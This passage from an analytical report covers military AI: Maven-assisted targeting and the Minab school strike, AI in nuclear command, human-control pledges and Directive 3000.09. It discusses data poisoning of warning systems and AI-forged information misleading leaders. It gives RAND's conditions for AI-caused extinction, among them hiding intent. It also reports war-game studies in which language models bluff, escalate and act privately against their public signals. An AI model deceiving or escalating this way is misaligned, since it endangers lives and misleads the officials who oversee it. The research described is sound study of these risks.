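Some later accounts attribute more of the targeting to AI than the evidence supports. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, state that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. But according to The Decoder, the Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets. Many of the rest may have come from older lists or Israeli intelligence.

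CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the larger figure, more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April. The U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) records that Caine gave the same total on 8 April for 38 days of fighting. He said 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets, which appear after the aircraft have taken off.

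Reports often describe the 13,000 targets as strikes. In May Stanley spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days", but Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* describes 13,000 airstrikes, and a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations referred to more than 13,000 strikes with AI assistance. The two counts can differ because two missiles can hit one target. Stanley said Maven helped with missions throughout the campaign, but the Pentagon has not said how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed.

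The pace varied widely. Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the second day probably added only a few hundred. The campaign averaged 342 a day.

It is also hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The military did not have Maven in 2003, but it had many more people working on targets.

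### How many minutes for each target

A single reviewer working around the clock on 1,000 targets a day would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams sharing the same work would have about 29 minutes for each. The table also includes a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

| Targets in a day | One reviewer | 20 parallel teams | 100 parallel teams |
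| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 342, the campaign's average | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |

Most of the review of the first day's targets probably took place beforehand. Caine said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning. If 20 teams had worked ten hours a day for the previous month, they could have spent six hours on each of the 1,000 targets, so the average of 86 seconds per target is not evidence that anyone rushed.

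Other evidence also suggests haste. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that the military may not have rechecked older targets, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks.

Extra teams help less with the final approval. If one three-star commander had personally approved 1,000 targets in a month of ten-hour days, he would have had 18 minutes for each, even if he did nothing else. He may have approved them in groups or shared the work with other commanders.

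There were about 105 dynamic targets a day, which 20 teams could easily handle on average. But a missile launcher can drive away and an aircraft can run low on fuel, so the officer may have only minutes, however many colleagues he has.

CSIS cites an assessment that, in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both handled the same number of targets, staff time per target fell by about 99%.

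Much of the time Maven saves may not have been spent on analysis. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, the old cell did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Twenty people could do a third as much if software collected all their data for them. Cukor's percentages are rough, and he was not describing that particular cell, but they support CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without making them much less careful. They also suggest that the military could lose this benefit if it cut too many staff.

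Staffing and review records would show how people reviewed targets in Iran if they included how many people worked on each step, how long they spent on each target, when they last checked its file, and how many proposals they refused. Refusing 150 of 1,000 targets would show that reviewers were using their own judgment. A single refusal could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that reviewers were approving almost anything.

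The Pentagon has not published these records. It released usage figures for Maven, whose classified use rose by 89% in a month, but declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers were calling parents to collect their children because bombs had begun to fall on Tehran. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

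Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, estimates that at least 157 people died. It has identified 123 children among them, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media have given death tolls of 168 and 175.

In March a preliminary US assessment found that the United States was at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Eight munitions experts told the Post that video appeared to show a Tomahawk missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. Despite this evidence, the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

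Central Command then ordered a full investigation. By October officials said the report had been almost complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The findings known so far come from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them to Bloomberg. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarizes Bloomberg's investigation in detail.

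The military's main target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show a wall around the school from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The people who prepared the target did not know it was a school.

It is less clear which images the targeting staff looked at. The New York Times reported that they used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The staff may have had poor images, or may not have recognised what was in them.

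Other safeguards had weakened. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the lists were out of date and that Hegseth's staff cuts stopped the work of updating them. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school before the strike, and the rules did not require it. Even with such a rule, one person working full time would have needed about six months to review the first day's 1,000 targets at an hour each.

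A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Its report is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a similar argument in March about the use of outdated intelligence.

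### What is known about AI's role in Minab

Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven under its old classification and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. This does not show that an AI model discovered the site or mistook a picture of a school for a base. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

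Bloomberg later reported that AI contributed to the failure because some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Officials did not know why the staff expected this. If the reports are accurate, this was a form of automation bias in which people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was correct.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people who know its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir has reportedly since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags problems people may have missed, much like the check some staff thought they already had.

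The published findings do not link the error to Claude or any other language model. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. NDTV's headline says an AI kill chain was "behind" the strike, which goes further than the evidence. An old database entry, a compressed schedule and missing reviewers could have produced the same result even if the records had been kept on paper.

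The full report may change this account. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part AI had played, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued.

### Does approval become a formality?

The US has consistently said that people make the targeting decisions. Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. In April he said that people are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. The Pentagon later said, in a statement quoted by NDTV, that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

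No public evidence contradicts the claim that people approved the strikes on Iran. Human approval is an important safeguard because a commander can consider information the software lacks, such as a ceasefire offer that arrived an hour earlier. It also makes a person answerable for the decision. Commanders believe slower targeting would have given Iran more time to fire the missiles the United States was trying to destroy.

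Critics think human approval can become a formality. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that people will simply rely on the machine's output, according to Klare. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, argues in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that human approval of a target list provides some supervision, but that how much anyone has investigated the targets is a separate question.

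The Minab strike supports Asaro's point. One person familiar with it told the Post that the building was an approved target, identified as a factory. Someone with the authority to refuse the target had therefore apparently approved it, though it is not publicly known who. The main problem was missing information. Rereading the same file might not have helped, but with more time someone could have ordered a new satellite image or asked another office about the site.

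The case against US practice is weaker than the case against Israel's early use of Lavender. Israeli officers reported how little time they spent on reviews and what they did not check, but no reviewer from the Iran campaign has given a similar public account. The critics may be right about Iran, but so far they can point to a plausible danger and one terrible mistake rather than evidence of how officers normally handled approvals.

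### Better data and fewer civilian deaths

The same technology could also prevent such mistakes. Stanley argued in May that people and machines both make errors and that each can catch the other's. Software can compare every target with recent images and public maps, a tedious task that people do badly when tired. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against sites such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for human review.

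Such a check might have saved the children in Minab. By 2017, anyone could see the school's play area on Google Earth, but the military's main database did not contain it. On an air-gapped network, staff would first need to bring in fresh copies of the maps. The check would need to use those maps because another copy of the military's database would have repeated the error.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Project Maven, told the Post that the biggest challenge is supplying a model with current and accurate data. He also said that checks have to keep up as pressure to find more targets increases. Software warnings are useful only if staff have time to investigate them. If the software had flagged one in ten of the first day's targets, staff would have had about 100 to examine, which is manageable before a war but much harder during one.

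Central Command has shown some interest in protecting civilians better. In a May memo, Cooper told his forces that this was a key part of their job, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). In October his command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm.

Commanders have time for more checks on targets chosen in advance, if they want it. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit such targets is different from acting quickly in combat, especially when a country chooses when to start the war. The building in Minab could not be moved, unlike a missile launcher, so the United States could have left it off the first day's list until someone had looked at a new photograph.

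## Nuclear command systems

An air force can postpone a strike to check a new photograph, but a president who is told that nuclear missiles are on their way has less than half an hour to decide whether to fire back. Governments therefore isolate the systems that carry nuclear orders more strictly than almost any others. People who doubt that an AI system could start a nuclear war often cite this isolation, since a program on the internet cannot reach the missiles. Isolation is a good argument that an AI system could not launch the weapons itself, but a much weaker argument that it could not start a war by misleading the people who can launch them.

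### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers everything a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States it works roughly like this:

1. **Early warning.** Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. The military uses both because a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to appear in the other.
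2. **Communications.** Cables, radio, satellites and special aircraft connect the warning centres, the president and the forces. Many of these links duplicate each other, so that some would survive an attack.
3. **Decision.** Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers at the Pentagon confirm the president's identity with a secret code.
4. **Launch.** The Pentagon sends a short coded message, which crews compare with codes locked in a safe. In a missile field, two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second pair in another bunker must do the same.

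A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who thinks newer weapons could leave leaders as little as three minutes to decide.

### Isolation and modernisation

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as isolated and opaque by design, and notes that nuclear-armed states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details. One American network for sending orders to nuclear forces is known to have used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, along with 1970s computers that could not have run malware written for modern machines.

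Early-warning systems are less separate from other military work than launch systems are. The satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also warn troops about shorter-range missiles, including those that Patriot crews try to shoot down, so the satellite data has to reach many users.

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment. The new machines are easier to repair and can check messages more thoroughly. But they depend on larger programs, more standard parts and regular updates from outside suppliers. An attacker who could never have found a working 1970s computer may be able to buy a modern component and study it.

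AI has only a small part in nuclear command so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published by War on the Rocks, the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than other uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning. They mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one area of progress. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to begin, because a program that looks for intruders has no part in judging whether missiles are coming. But it needs wide access to the networks it protects, so its makers and updates need careful checking.

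### Could an outside system issue a launch order?

To trigger a nuclear launch, an AI system on the public internet would have to get a correctly formatted message onto an isolated network, with codes that exist mainly on sealed cards. Greater intelligence would not help much with guessing a long random code. Several people would then have to act on the message. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former officer at the Pentagon's command centre writes that nuclear policy never let "a machine, a single technician, or an unexplained process become the last word".

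Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found a way for hackers to take over a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. He learned of it from military officials. According to Blair, the Navy then required crews to confirm any unexpected launch order through a second source before acting on it. This gave crews a way to detect a false order even if hackers controlled the transmitter.

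An outsider probably could not launch American missiles by sending an order, although someone with inside help would have a better chance. There is much less public evidence about the other eight nuclear-armed states, some of which have far smaller budgets for protecting their systems.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders before they could order it. Under certain conditions, the system could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, according to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. Someone who could make its sensors falsely indicate that Moscow had been destroyed would not need to forge an order, and the operator might have no one to check with. Two former US arms-control officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* think that Russia needs an automated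 chain of command but the United States doesn't.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning centre, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Data for a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned within about six minutes that none had detected any missiles.

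The false warning on 3 June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip reportedly worth 46 cents. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed two missiles, then more than 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, while the sensors again showed nothing. The fault returned three days later.

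In both alarms, the false data came from inside the isolated system rather than from an intruder, and the air gap gave operators no way to tell it from a real attack. The American officers could check the data against independent readings within minutes, whereas the operators at Natanz, who had also trusted a screen that showed false readings, had no independent readings to compare it with.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Ground radars could not yet have detected a real missile, so Petrov could not use them to check the warning. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. As an engineer who had worked on the satellite system, he also knew that it was new and had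 faults. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

Orlando argues that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed on the warning as real. This is probably too strong, since they might have waited a few minutes to see whether the radars confirmed it. Still, an officer trained only to follow the procedure might not have made the decision Petrov made. The case supports having a person in the loop, but it also suggests that the value of this safeguard depends heavily on what that person knows.

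An earlier alarm shows why a stated level of confidence can mislead. Orlando writes that on 5 October 1960, a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the rising moon. As with the Patriot's hostile labels, the chance that such a warning is correct depends partly on how rare real attacks are. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at the United States or the Soviet Union, so every warning of one has been false.

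### How AI could mislead the people in command

False alarms are also the best argument for using AI in early warning. A program that compared each radar signal with the position of the moon could have dismissed the 1960 alarm at once. Congress similarly described AI in the defence act for 2025 as an opportunity to strengthen the security of warning networks.

The same program could remove the separate checks that worked in 1979. If it combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an officer might see one confident answer where his predecessors had two sources that disagreed. He would also need access to the original readings. The program's error rate would be hard to measure because, as RSIS points out, there is little data to train or test such a system. Engineers can simulate an attack, but they cannot anticipate every natural event that might resemble one.

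Data poisoning is also a danger in nuclear command systems. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it worries many experts, including former military officials. RSIS warns that it could stay hidden until a crisis.

Leaders also get information from outside NC3. They read the news, take phone calls and receive intelligence summaries, some of which language models now help to write. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, after reading a fake news story in which Israel threatened to destroy his country. He could not order a launch by himself, and the exchange went no further. But an air gap around NC3 would not have kept the story from reaching him, and AI makes convincing forgeries of documents, voices and video much cheaper to produce.

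An AI agent inside a nuclear command network could also be dangerous if it failed to issue an order, because the government that found it might conclude that a rival was preparing to attack and issue an order itself. That government could have only minutes to decide whether the rival had sent the agent or lost control of it, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

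In 2018, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of nuclear work, were concerned that computers might upset the basic rules of nuclear deterrence and lead people into devastating choices (World Economic Forum, 2018). False warnings lead to such choices most directly, but a government could also act rashly if it merely believed that a rival's AI could find all of its submarines.

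### RAND's study of extinction

A different RAND team asked in 2025 whether AI could kill every human. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, explains the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

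The team assumed that an AI system had somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. This overstates what a system could launch, because thousands of those warheads are in storage or waiting for dismantlement. The team still concluded that some people would probably survive. Humans are too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

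The conclusion is reasonable, and the team did not apply it to every danger, finding that engineered diseases were a plausible extinction threat. But the study has little bearing on whether AI could start a nuclear war. The team assumed that an AI system controlled the weapons and did not examine how it might gain that control. They also considered only whether an attempt at extinction could succeed, not whether an AI system would make one.

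Vermeer also lists four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the means to continue without human support. He adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But a nuclear war could start by accident, without any of these four things, if a leader believed a false warning. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

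### Language models in war games

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In one 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play all eight countries in a 14-turn simulation. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training.

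Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both models moved at the same time. Occasionally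 the program imitated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, without telling the opponent.

The models bluffed and tried to anticipate each other's thinking. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

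Time limits changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against the other models without a deadline, but 75% of those with one. Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. Each percentage comes from four to eight games, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would win. The results are better evidence that a model that seems passive in one test can become aggressive when conditions change.

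A simulated leader is weak evidence about real command. The models had only the information in the prompt, with no advisers, allies or public to satisfy, and nobody would die if they chose badly. Payne's scoring produced a winner in every game, which may have made compromise look like defeat, whereas real leaders on both sides can count avoiding war as a success. No government is known to let a language model choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Newer models have also replaced all three that Payne tested.

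The experiments are more relevant to advice. A president's staff might ask a model to list the options in a crisis or predict a rival's response. If the model rarely suggests backing down, the staff may not seriously consider doing so either. Payne thinks simulations can help analysts only if researchers first calibrate them against human reasoning. A more useful experiment would compare the decisions of teams of experienced officials with and without a model to consult. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from August 2026, adds tests on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but it too evaluates what models tend to do by themselves.

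### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different things.

| Pledge | What people are to control | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Policy, which a president can change |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Policy |
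| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | NC3 systems, including any that use AI | Not binding |
| US Senate committee, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Draft law |
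| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Major military operations | Spoken understanding |

The American, British and French policies are much stronger than the Biden–Xi statement because the word "informing" extends human control to the warnings and assessments that a leader receives. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could keep that promise even if an AI system produced the only warning its president saw. The statement was still valuable, because China had long resisted nuclear talks and its own official summary repeated the point.

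The defence act for 2025, whose text appears in AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, sets out a US policy that AI should not compromise the checking of messages from commanders or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The act sets no penalty for breaking this policy and no test for whether it has been broken.

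The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of NC3 and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on it. RSIS reports that 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Britain and France opposed it even though it quoted their own policy with approval. They and the United States objected that it ignored the benefits AI could bring to NC3, while Russia thought nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The objection about benefits has some merit, but the resolution only required people to remain in control and did not forbid AI in early warning.

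A 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document. Negotiators had already dropped language on AI in nuclear command from the draft. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed that language in earlier drafts. That October, India told the United Nations that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

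The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

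Trump and Xi discussed human control more broadly when they met in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The two presidents also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin, Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Without a written agreement, officials in Washington and Beijing could sincerely disagree about which operations are major and what counts as human involvement.

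### Why other states cannot verify the pledges

Unlike a missile silo, the software that interprets a radar signal does not show up in satellite photographs. To check it, inspectors would need access to a state's most secret networks. Few states would allow this, because what the inspectors learned could help their own government attack those networks. Even if one did, engineers could install different software after the inspectors left.

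An officer with three minutes to decide and one AI-generated assessment could still satisfy the pledge of human control, so seeing a person at the controls would not show that the person has meaningful control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of automation. A shared definition would clarify what counts as a breach, but it would not help either country detect one.

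States may also have reason to exaggerate how much they have automated. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened NATO with nuclear weapons. Some participants were told that Russian leaders would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others that a computer would do so automatically if NATO intervened. Fakti reports that the automated threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use the weapons, and made the politicians about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, and a survey cannot reproduce a real crisis. But if a government thinks automation makes its threats more convincing, its rivals have less reason to believe its promise to keep a human in control.

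Townhall's columnist concludes that agreements should focus on behaviour that others can observe. A US–China hotline for AI incidents, which Jiang also proposes, would meet that standard because each side would know whether the other answered. Taking missiles off high alert, which India has long supported at the United Nations, would also meet it to some extent. If a state kept its warheads in separate buildings from its missiles, its rivals might see trucks moving between them, and its leaders would have hours to discover that a warning was false. The nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to fire fear that an enemy could destroy the missiles before anyone had put the warheads back.

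## Rules on human control: US policy and the United Nations talks

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets rules for designing, testing and approving weapons that can choose their own targets. The Pentagon wrote the directive, applies it and can change it, so its value to everyone else depends partly on whether anyone outside the chain of command could tell if officials broke it.

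### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Removing "human" did not change the definition's meaning, because the 2023 version defines an operator as a person.

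The definition depends on who selects the target and does not mention AI. A gun that follows simple programmed rules can be autonomous, while a drone with an advanced AI model is not autonomous if a person picks each target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Rough equivalent | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Human in the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Human on the loop | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
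| Other autonomous | The weapon | Human out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment |

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator selects an individual target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon chooses which tanks to hit and is therefore autonomous. The distinction is useful because it stops officials from approving a whole class of targets and claiming that a person selected each one.

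### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "in the loop". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard requires people to be involved more broadly in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control.

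A commander could meet this standard by studying a stretch of desert, concluding that only enemy vehicles are there, and launching a weapon that picks its targets an hour later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

The wording, like that of Britain's policy, is flexible so that it can cover both missile defence and planned air strikes. But an outsider cannot determine whether judgment was "appropriate". If an officer spent 20 seconds on a target, the Pentagon could say that was appropriate in the circumstances.

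Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take on its own. That rule might have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, when an order to make Patriot launchers ready caused one to fire. An investigator could test the controls or compare a weapon's records with the commander's orders. But the directive only provides for "relevant personnel" to audit the technology and its data, and it gives the public no right to see the results.

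### The senior review

Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development can begin: the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon goes through a second review before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers must verify that the weapon allows human judgment, that lawyers have examined it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

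A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires new reviews. This rule will be hard to apply to a weapon whose makers replace its AI model every few months, because someone has to decide each time whether the change is substantial.

The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriot crews have killed friendly airmen. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

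The public cannot tell whether officials follow these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any of them. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had reviewed some in secret, or they had classified some as semi-autonomous to avoid the review.

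The 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons added a flowchart and a working group to advise officials. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that these changes made the process much clearer without imposing major new limits on the weapons. The additions help officials follow the rules but do little to help outsiders check compliance.

### Software that only recommends targets

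The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". US forces used Palantir's Maven to help choose targets in Iran. Because Maven carries no explosives and leaves the formal decision to a person, the Pentagon can treat it as decision-support software that the directive does not cover.

Counting Maven as part of a weapon might not change much. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and prioritise targets, provided that an operator decides which to attack. If Maven counted as one, the directive's rules on testing and clear controls would apply, but the senior review would not.

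One approval is therefore enough to exempt a system from the senior review, and the directive does not specify how long the operator must look or what evidence he must see. One Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target when using Lavender. The directive does not bind Israel, but a US system used that way could still count as semi-autonomous.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense, because a wrong entry in a target database can kill as many people as a faulty missile. But it is hard to decide which software to include, since maps, translation tools and weather forecasts also influence targeting. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every such program, they would soon be approving them with little scrutiny. The Pentagon could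 limit the review to software that nominates or ranks targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

The directive requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons, although it leaves the detailed methods to other officials. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The larger omission is that the directive does not cover AI outside weapons.

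### Presidential Memorandum 11

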